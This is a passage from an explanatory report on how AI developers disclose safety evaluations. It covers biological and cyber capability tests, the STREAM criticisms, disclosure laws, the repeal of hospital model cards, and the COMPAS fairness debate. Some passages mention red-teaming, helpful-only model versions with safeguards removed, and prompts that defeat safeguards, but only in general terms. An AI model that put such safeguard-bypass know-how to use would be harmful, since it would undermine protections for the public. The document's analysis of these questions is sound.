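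The companies often left out different things. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no scores for human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no labelled intervals. Each company could therefore improve its report by including something a competitor already reports.

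Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the scores were plausibly too close to tell which did better. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had, which makes the model look better by comparison on that test.

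The o3 report shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer.

| Version of the test | o1 (older model) | o3 (newer model) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers | 35% | 44% |

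The newer model was nine points better at troubleshooting virology experiments on the harder version, but seemed to have made no progress on the easier one. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, so better models could no longer score higher. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might hide an improvement. It did explain clearly how it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

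Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. It gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan several steps of an attack. With so few questions, a score of 50% would also have a 95% confidence interval of about 17 points either way.

None of the three reports gave a sample question for any test, even though OpenAI had published redacted ones in earlier research. The reports also lacked full details of elicitation and didn't state which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues think developers may have worried about helping attackers, revealing commercial secrets, or letting future models learn the questions. They argue that publishing one question, with sensitive details such as the name of the virus removed, would carry little risk.

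All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree with some of their judgements. They let the companies challenge the findings before publication. They looked only at benchmarks, leaving out expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from a model) and uplift trials, so the reports contained more safety evidence than these scores reflect. Reports seem to them to have become more detailed over time.

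### Scores without a pass mark

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs two websites that track AI companies' safety work and safety claims, criticised developers in 2025 for publishing scores without saying what score would have counted as dangerous. If a developer reports 60% on a weapons test and concludes that its model is safe, it can draw the same conclusion when its next model scores 75%. Outsiders can't show that the developer has loosened its standard, because it never said what score would be too high.

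Human performance can serve as a rough threshold for concern. If a model does clearly worse than experts on a well-run test, the result is some reassurance. A model that does better isn't necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out, but the developer needs to explain why the high score is acceptable.

Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had partly explained how they use test results to judge whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's safety framework describes "indicative thresholds", results that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level, but the o3 report did not state them. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how it would combine the results into a decision. If a model passed four thresholds and failed three, readers could not tell what Anthropic would conclude.

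Developers can reply that a fixed pass mark would be falsely precise, because tests are new and imperfect and experts may need to weigh several kinds of evidence together. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes its decisions as holistic and led by experts. Reed and colleagues accept that this approach can be justified. They ask only that developers publish, in advance, an example of the results that would signal a much higher risk than expected, and they would let developers revise it later. This request seems modest, because a developer that changes its mind would only have to explain why.

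Reports from 2026 are more specific in places. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 stayed below numerical thresholds it had set in advance for the biological tests most relevant to its top risk level, "Critical", though the model exceeded the baselines on some knowledge tests. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.5 fell short of Critical for cyberattacks because it could not, on its own, produce complete working attacks on well-defended real targets. Readers can at least check the next model against that description.

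Anthropic used both numbers and judgement to decide whether Claude Opus 4.7 could automate AI research. It found no sustained doubling in the speed of AI progress, and the executive responsible for its safety framework judged that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. The executive relied on conversations with employees and observation of their work, which outsiders cannot repeat. The institute's panel found that numerical thresholds were still rare across the industry.

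### Safety results for four models from 2026

Readers can also use the institute's evidence to compare what four developers reported about dangerous capabilities in the first half of 2026. Each developer has its own risk scale.

| Model | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Requires strong safeguards, but below the level for creating novel weapons | Roughly similar to the previous model, Opus 4.6; no formal risk level |
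| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | "High", below "Critical" | "High", below "Critical" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Below the alert threshold | Reached the alert threshold, but not the critical capability level |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | "High" without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them | "Moderate" |

A "High" from OpenAI and a "High" from Meta may not mean the same thing, and Anthropic has no obvious equivalent to Google's alert threshold. The table therefore can't show which model is most dangerous. Readers would need results from the same tests under the same conditions, but the developers mostly chose different tests. For cyberattacks, Anthropic used public benchmarks and an attempt to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI used 15 simulated network attacks and a search for new flaws in widely used software, among other tests. Google used a set of challenges it had developed with an outside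 partner.

Results also depend on whether the safeguards are on. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get from the model, while a test with them off shows what someone who found a way around them could get. A reader needs both figures to judge how much of the safety comes from safeguards that might fail.

Meta gave the clearest contrast between versions of a model. It tested Muse Spark for chemical and biological risks in its normal form, in a "helpful-only" form that does not refuse harmful requests, and in the Meta AI product. It could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack if released without safeguards, and it relied on the safeguards to reduce the risk. Anthropic's biological tests also included helpful-only versions. For cyberattacks, OpenAI tested a version close to the released one and another with fewer refusals. The institute's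 entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions a reasoning mode called Deep Think but does not specify which safeguards were active.

Some published figures have become much less useful. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on the first attempt. Anthropic acknowledged that leading models were close to the maximum score on tests of this kind, so the result can't show whether one model is much more capable than another. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute are more informative. The model completed about five hours' worth of a simulated attack on a company network that would take a skilled person more than ten hours.

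Other developers published much less. xAI published Grok 4.1's test results on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks but assigned no risk level and reported nothing on whether the model could automate AI research. The institute found no results of biological or cyber risk tests for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real software. Anthropic used the same benchmark in its risk assessment, but Z.ai presented the score as a measure of capability and drew no conclusion about safety.

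### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model (one of the most powerful models) or a substantially modified version. The report must summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its own safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
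- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- other steps the developer took to follow its framework.

The Future of Life Institute lists matching provisions in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois law also requires independent audits.

These duties are narrower than what campaigners want. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model's effect on one suicidal user is therefore outside this part of the law. Developers decide in their own frameworks what to assess, and their summaries of the results need not include a score, a sample question or a pass mark. A report could therefore comply with SB 53 without meeting most of STREAM's criteria.

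SB 53 also lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, an area the institute's panel found companies had neglected.

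The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories promise to test their most powerful models with methods that are at least state of the art. The tests should be reproducible, and their results should hold up outside the test itself. Signatories send the full report on a model to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing large-scale risks. They can remove sensitive details from the summary.

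The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, but the White House did not initially publish the framework. On 9 September, a coalition including the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote to President Trump, urging him to release it and objecting to a confidential process that would give the government priority access to new systems.

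Later that month, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. These create no legal duty to publish safety results.

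## The case for requiring less disclosure

Publishing test results costs a developer money, and the results do little good unless somebody reads, understands and acts on them. Some companies and regulators think this often doesn't happen when disclosure is compulsory, and that developers should have to publish less. The US government took this view in October 2026, when it abolished a requirement to provide model cards for predictive tools in the software that most American hospitals use.

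### The rule on 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies software for keeping patients' records. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals and about three quarters of office-based doctors use it, according to an ONC report cited by the California Department of Justice (2026).

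Much of this software includes predictive tools. One might warn that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and another might estimate the risk that a patient will soon be back in hospital. HHS (2023) announced a rule called HTI-1, under which developers had to show users 31 "source attributes" of each tool from January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the end of the duty, summarises what they covered:

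- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use and patients;
- its known risks and limits;
- the data it learned from;
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs;
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

This resembles the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, and both sides of the dispute called it a model card. HTI-1 also required developers to manage the tools' risks.

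In December 2025, ONC proposed removing both duties as part of a plan to cut 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, cuts only 14 and revises seven (Vaidya 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as significantly scaled back. The rule still removes the model card requirement, with effect from 28 December 2026.

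### Why ONC removed the cards

In the proposed rule, published on 29 December (Federal Register, 2025), ONC argued mainly that hardly anyone used the cards. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to look at them while treating patients. The cards had been available since the start of the year, but ONC knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one, or that the requirement had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients.

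When ONC introduced the duty, it expected hospitals to use the cards to choose more accurate tools. It estimated that better detection of sepsis alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. By December 2025, it had seen no research showing that the cards had improved hospitals' choices, and it concluded that its original assumption was wrong.

Developers also complained that the duty applied to companies with certified software but not to the many other technology companies that sell AI for healthcare. The developers' trade association called this "simply unacceptable". ONC had tried to encourage consistent rules across the industry but acknowledged that it lacked the legal authority to impose them.

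Some of the burden does look pointless. A related requirement covered predictive tools that used any item on a standard list of patient data. The list included the patient's phone number and the type of phone, which few such tools would need. ONC proposed shortening that list but abolishing the cards altogether.

Politics was also a factor. ONC had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, on racial equity and on safe AI, and President Trump revoked both on 20 January 2025. He then ordered agencies to undo earlier actions that conflicted with a policy of American dominance in AI.

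According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC repeated in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC added that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. In the text of the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also predicts that easier certification will bring in new companies and give hospitals and doctors more products to choose from.

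### What the duty cost

HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. As Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, this is the present value of saving $108.1 million every year from 2027 onward, discounted at 7% a year. ONC's list had 707 active certifications in mid-2025, so the annual saving is roughly $150,000 per certification.

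That figure covers the whole rule, including many old requirements that have nothing to do with AI, so it is an upper limit on what the cards cost. Over ten years, before discounting, HTI-5 saves about $1.1 billion. If the cards had delivered the full $3 billion that ONC once expected from sepsis detection, they would have been worth almost three times that. They would have justified their cost at 36% of ONC's estimate, and probably at much less.

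However, the $3 billion benefit was the top of ONC's range, and it depended on hospitals reading the cards and choosing better tools because of them. If nobody reads the cards and developers don't change their behaviour, there is no benefit to justify even a small cost.

### The objections

A large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters thought ONC had considered the wrong readers. A doctor on a night shift won't study a tool's validation data before responding to an alert, but the hospital committee that decides whether to buy the tool might, and so might the safety team that investigates when something goes wrong. Both could compare what the vendor promised with how the tool performed. ONC acknowledged that transparency was valuable but still removed the requirement.

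ONC had also looked for evidence that administrators used the cards. But the feedback it got from developers was about clinicians in the middle of treating patients, when anyone would expect the cards to go unread.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, set out the fullest objection in a February 2026 letter. His office had been asking hospitals since August 2022 how they dealt with racial bias in commercial decision tools. Many replied that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased, and that vendors kept important information secret. Some had removed race from the data without checking whether this reduced bias. Bonta concluded that hospitals needed more information from vendors and that the cards were a first step.

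The inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory, so it is better evidence that hospitals lacked information than that the cards supplied it. A card is also the vendor's own account of its tool, but unlike a general assurance, it commits the vendor to specific statements that a hospital can check.

Bonta also answered ONC's other arguments. He noted that an executive order does not excuse an agency from justifying a change of policy. If some hospitals found the cards hard to use, he argued, ONC should improve them. He thought trustworthy tools would spread faster, so transparency could encourage innovation.

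Other regulators cover the safety of algorithms less fully than ONC claims. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the tools in record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. These probably include one of Bonta's examples, an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book their slots. The University of California, San Francisco reported that the algorithm was biased, and clinics double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than others.

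The anti-discrimination rule would cover such a tool, but it places the duty on hospitals and other healthcare providers, who must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability. ONC is relying on this rule even though its decision to remove the cards will make finding this out harder, as the California Department of Justice argues.

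Developers have a better case on unequal treatment. Bonta replied that certified software is so widespread that ONC's standards affect the whole industry, and that ONC should not lower its standards to those of the least regulated companies. But a certified company would still face requirements that an uncertified competitor does not. Another of Bonta's examples supports the developers' point. In a study led by the Cedars-Sinai medical centre, two language models left out medication for a patient with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case stated the patient's race, but suggested it when the case did not. A doctor who consulted such a model outside the record software would not have seen a card under HTI-1.

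The EHR Association (2026), the developers' trade association, welcomed HTI-5 in general terms. It was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but did not mention the cards in its statement.

### Whether anyone reads the cards

The evidence on this is thin. ONC relied on what developers had told it and on a lack of published research. Developers had an interest in ending the duty, and the cards had existed for less than a year when ONC proposed to abolish them, which left researchers little time to publish a study. Software can record which screens people open, so developers or hospitals could perhaps have counted how often staff looked at the cards, but ONC gave no such count in its proposal.

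The evidence on the other side is more about whether people want the cards than whether they use them. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, received just over 150 responses to a survey in March 2025. About 90% of respondents rated transparency in AI as important. Support was especially strong for disclosing models' limitations and risks, and for testing models for bias in real use. But people who join such a coalition probably value transparency more than most, and people who call information important may not read it.

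The coalition has also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. The California Department of Justice cites this as a sign of demand, and it is stronger evidence than the survey. But it also supports ONC's case, because hospitals that want the cards may be able to get them without a federal rule.

*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a handbook on AI governance for academic medical centres, comes closest to showing how hospitals used the cards. The handbook's checklist requires centres to obtain the source attributes before accepting a clinical AI tool. The handbook also reports that HTI-1 led several major centres to adopt the model card format because they had to document tools they had built. But a handbook describes what hospitals should do, and large teaching hospitals are likely to have more AI specialists than small rural ones.

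Neither ONC nor Bonta cited a study that counted how often staff opened the cards, tested whether staff understood them, or compared hospitals' decisions with and without them. Researchers could test the effect on decisions with a simple experiment. They could ask hospital purchasing committees to choose between two sepsis tools, one clearly better than the other, and show the cards to a random half of the committees. If the committees with cards chose the better tool no more often than the others, ONC's case would be much stronger.

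Other research is only indirectly relevant. Clinicians in the interview study described earlier found it hard to know what an AUROC meant in practice, so a card that gave only that figure might not help them even if they read it. On the other hand, the three companies in *Gender Shades* reduced the gaps in their error rates after Buolamwini and Gebru published them. Those results came from outsiders, and a developer may not feel the same pressure from its own card. But if developers improve a tool because they know they will have to publish its results, patients can benefit even when no hospital reads the card, and counting readers would not measure that benefit.

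### Misuse, trade secrets, lawsuits and length

The most serious argument for publishing less about language models is that results on dangerous abilities could help an attacker. A full report on tests of biological or cyber abilities might reveal which model is most capable, which prompts drew out the dangerous ability and which safeguards failed.

Some of these details are much more dangerous to disclose than others. A prompt that defeats a safeguard is useful to every attacker who reads it, so a developer has good reason to withhold it, at least until it has fixed the problem. An attacker can learn little from an overall score beyond which model to try. The number of questions and the scores of human experts are even less useful to an attacker, although outsiders need both to interpret the result. Reed and colleagues thought that even publishing a redacted sample question would carry little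 risk.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A competitor might learn something from a detailed description of the training data, which the HTI-1 cards covered. Performance figures reveal much less. If a company discloses that its sepsis alert catches 80% of cases and that one alert in four is correct, a competitor learns what performance it has to beat but not how to achieve it.

Published figures may also be used in court, as Wan and colleagues noted. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products, according to the California Department of Justice. Cases like this give companies a reason to publish fewer figures, but also to make sure the ones they publish are accurate. Withholding figures also offers limited protection in the United States, because courts can often order a company to hand over internal test results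 during a lawsuit.

More worryingly, companies might avoid tests whose results they would have to publish. If a rule covers only the tests a company has chosen to run, a company that runs none has nothing to disclose. Regulators can prevent this by requiring the tests as well as the results, but that makes the rule more expensive, and regulators then have to decide which tests to require.

Finally, long reports can make important results hard to find. Mitchell and colleagues envisioned reports of one or two pages, whereas HTI-1 called for 31 items per tool, and system cards for language models are much longer than either. A developer can mention a bad result deep inside a long report and truthfully say it disclosed the result. Most proposals for fuller reporting would make the problem worse by adding results for each group, calibration plots and details of test conditions.

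Specialists do use that space, however. Reed and colleagues could identify what each company had omitted only because the reports were detailed enough to compare. Long reports are mainly a problem for readers who have no shorter version.

### Options between full publication and none

Developers and regulators can limit disclosure in several ways without giving it up altogether.

| Option | Who sees the full results | What the public sees |
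|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The developer, and sometimes an outside reviewer | The report without its sensitive details |
| Confidential reporting | A regulator or auditor | A summary or nothing |
| Disclosure by contract | The buyer | Usually nothing |
| Short summary with a full report behind it | Anyone who looks | Everything, with the main points first |

Redaction suits results that are mostly harmless but include a few dangerous details. However, readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides instructions for making a weapon or an embarrassing test result. California's SB 53 asks developers to justify their own redactions, but a public assurance from an outside reviewer, which the STREAM checklist accepts in place of withheld details, is more convincing.

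With confidential reporting, a regulator can examine details that would be risky to publish, as the AI Office can under the European Union's code of practice. The public then has to trust the regulator to notice problems and act on them.

A recent Medicare pilot called WISeR illustrates the drawback. In six states, AI systems help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments, and the companies that supply the systems earn part of their fee from the money that denials save. In the first three months, according to Nonalgorithmic, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency did not tell the public, and the details came out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

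In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the reviewers overturned none of the AI's approvals, they approved 58% of the requests it had not (22 of every 38). The agency's monitoring had some value, since the agency found problems and demanded corrections. But patients and doctors in Texas did not know how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI. They might never have found out if a private auditor had held the records, because public records laws generally apply to government bodies.

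After HTI-5, hospitals will have to rely mainly on contracts for disclosure. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates a model. Hospitals will also have to monitor the tools themselves, because ONC will no longer require developers to do so. A large hospital group can probably insist on such terms, but a small hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. Developers may not gain as much as they hope, since answering different questionnaires from dozens of hospitals could cost them more than completing one standard card. A voluntary standard, such as the Coalition for Health AI's card, would reduce this duplication.

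A short summary suits readers who don't have time for the full report. For a sepsis alert, a doctor mainly needs to know which patients it is for, what share of cases it misses, what share of its alerts are right, and where and when it was tested. The purchasing committee can read the rest. If developers choose what goes into the summary, they will be tempted to pick their best figures, so a regulator or professional body would need to decide in advance what it must include.

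ONC could have combined a summary of this kind with a longer document for purchasers. According to Pennic, the requirement ONC abolished included building and maintaining screens that showed the source attributes to clinicians at the point of care. A few lines on the screen and an ordinary document for the hospital's committee would probably have cost less than screens for all 31 attributes, which ONC said clinicians rarely opened.

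## Whether a gap between groups shows a fault in the model

When a model does worse for one group than another, critics usually treat the gap as a fault in the model. Developers often reply that a faultless model would show the same gap. Developers are sometimes right, which limits what readers can conclude from the group results that Mitchell and colleagues wanted on model cards.

### The COMPAS dispute

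The best-known argument of this kind concerns COMPAS, software developed by Northpointe that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked who had been arrested again within two years. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Flagged" means scored medium or high.

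| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive and false negative rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black ones.

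Northpointe replied that a flag meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. In the company's own study, COMPAS also ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, scoring 67% for Black defendants and 69% for white defendants on a measure similar to AUROC. Other researchers defended the tool because its scores were well calibrated for both groups.

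### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sets of figures are connected. If *p* is a group's base rate, then:

false positive rate = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × sensitivity

The formula can be derived by counting people. For example, a model might have a sensitivity of 70% and a PPV of 60% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

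| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| All people flagged, if 60% of flags are right | 583 | 350 |
| People flagged in error | 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

Because 40% of all flags are wrong, the group with more reoffenders gets more wrong flags as well as more correct ones. It also has fewer non-reoffenders, so its false positive rate is higher. The model could instead have a false positive rate of 20% and a sensitivity of 70% in both groups, but then its PPV would be 78% in one and 60% in the other. A judge would then have good reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

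Unequal base rates made some gap unavoidable for COMPAS but did not determine its size. If the tool had caught white reoffenders as often as Black ones, with the same PPV, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 32% and the gap about 13 points instead of 21. Northpointe would have needed a better tool to achieve this. Chouldechova also found large gaps at a higher threshold for a flag than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

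Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups;
- people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

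A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A little algebra shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do not. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

This rearranges to *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *y* ÷ (1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too. The exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. The right side then becomes 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and *p* can take any value.

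The theorem applies to a judge's private estimates as well as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that no method can come close to meeting all three conditions unless its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They did not say which condition to give up. They consider calibration crucial, but think it may still be important to know when a tool fails the other two.

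### How the choice of rate decides who looks right

A tool like COMPAS can look fair when its developer publishes only the PPV for each group, and biased when a critic publishes only the false positive rates. ProPublica published the four counts for each group, so readers could also calculate the figures that supported Northpointe.

The same problem arises in medicine. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) trained a model to read chest X-rays and tested it on 1,757 images from five racial groups. For the label "no finding", specificity differed significantly between the groups, but AUROC did not. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but the same threshold produced a different balance of errors. A false positive for "no finding" is an ill patient whom the model labels as healthy, so a developer who published only AUROC would have left out a gap that matters to patients.

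The rate that matters most depends on what happens to the people a model flags. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives flagged defendants longer sentences. If a flag added 12 months, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. Some programmes instead give flagged people extra support. The main concern would then be the false negative rate, because people the model misses would go without help.

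### Whether the base rates are right

Northpointe's defence is weaker if the recorded base rates are wrong. ProPublica could count only new arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch Black reoffenders more often than white ones, the true base rates are closer together than the recorded 51% and 39%.

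*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists had assembled their two-year dataset. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes PPV substantially but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so the central finding still holds. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) objects to the two-year cut-off, under which a flagged defendant arrested in the 25th month counts as a false positive.

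Chouldechova also checked whether other differences between defendants explained the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7. The remaining gap does not prove a fault in the model, because Black and white defendants with similar records may still reoffend at different rates.

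### Why the best possible model can show a gap

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Even an ideal model, which gives each person the true probability of an outcome given the available information, will usually perform differently across groups, because some groups contain more people whose outcomes are hard to predict.

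One of their cases is "covariate shift", in which the groups have different characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk whatever their group. Their simulation has one input, which could represent a blood test result. The average result is −2 in one group and 0 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The risk of disease rises with the result in the same way for everyone, from 27% at −2 to 50% at 0. With a threshold of 50%, the ideal model would perform roughly as follows.

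| | Average result −2 | Average result 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the disease | 28% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 4% | 60% |
| Specificity | 99% | 60% |
| PPV | 55% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 60% |

The model finds 60% of cases in one group and 4% in the other, although it treats any two people with the same test result the same way. It is also more accurate for the group in which it misses nearly every case. No other model could produce better probabilities from this blood test. The gap could still be a good reason to look for a better test or lower the threshold, since the missed patients are just as ill.

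Pfohl and colleagues would publish a "controlled" comparison alongside the usual results for each group, to show how much of a gap comes from differences like these. If a model is 90% accurate for young people and 70% accurate for old people, its accuracy will be 86% in a group that is 80% young and 74% in a group that is 20% young. The tester gives more weight to old people in the whole test set until its mix of ages matches the older group's, then recalculates the accuracy. If the result matches the older group's actual accuracy, age explains the gap. If the result is 74% but the older group's actual accuracy is 68%, six points remain unexplained.

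They tried this on census survey data from California. One model predicted whether working adults earned more than $50,000, and another predicted whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. Both used characteristics such as age and education. Differences in these characteristics explained more of the variation between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. Adding race or ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs also improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other inputs left out something relevant.

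Controlled comparisons can also hide a model's faults. If a developer trained a model on too few old people, the comparison would make the gap look like an effect of age, even though the developer could reduce it by collecting more data. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot always separate a poorly fitted model's errors from unavoidable ones. They recommend using knowledge of the field to choose what to control for.

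### When equal results hide a fault

A model can also pass every test on skewed data and still be wrong. In another simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, a person's chance of appearing in the data depends on both group and outcome. True cases from one group have a 50% chance of appearing, true cases from the other have a 25% chance, and everyone else has an 80% chance.

Among patients whose real risk is 30% in both groups, the records would then show the disease in about 21% of one group and 12% of the other. A model could learn these figures, and a calibration plot drawn from the same records would look perfect for both groups, even though the model would underestimate everyone's risk, especially in the second group.

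Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, describe a real case in which the data measured the wrong thing. A widely used American algorithm for identifying patients with high health risks gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. Its developers had used the cost of care as a substitute for the need for it. Tests of how well the algorithm predicted costs could not have revealed this problem, so researchers had to compare its scores with how ill the patients were.

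### How small groups produce gaps by chance

If a model's accuracy is *a* in a test on *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(*a* × (1 − *a*) ÷ *n*)

For an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 2 points when the model is tested on 1,000 people and 9 points when it is tested on 40. A model that is really 90% accurate for a group could therefore easily score 82% on a sample of 40 people from that group. Sensitivity is even harder to measure because it depends only on the people who have the disease. If 10% of the 40 people have it, there are four cases, and missing one lowers sensitivity from 100% to 75%.

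Groups shrink quickly when characteristics are combined. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a test set of 5,000 patients from American diabetes records. Of the 2,689 women in it, 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

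*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, shows that a gap between groups can be weak evidence of a fault. The system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items in an unknown language and 4 of 46 safe items in English, a gap of 8 percentage points. One fewer mistake among the 12 items would have closed the gap, and the confidence interval for their error rate ran from 5% to 45%.

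Some groups are too small to provide convincing evidence whatever the results, a problem that *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) examines. For example, if a model rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a four-person group about 6% of the time by chance. The usual standard for statistical significance requires a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, so even four rejections out of four would not meet it.

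For the same reason, "no significant difference" may simply mean that the test was too small. Herlihy and colleagues found no clear differences in false negative rates between their patient groups, but the intervals were so wide that they called the result inconclusive and warned against reading it as evidence of equal performance. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit's output looks the same whether there is no gap or the group was too small to reveal one. In their tests on synthetic data, whether a gap reached significance depended more on how large it was relative to the smallest detectable gap than on its size alone. Developers who report no gap could therefore also publish the smallest gap their test could have detected.

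### Testing many groups

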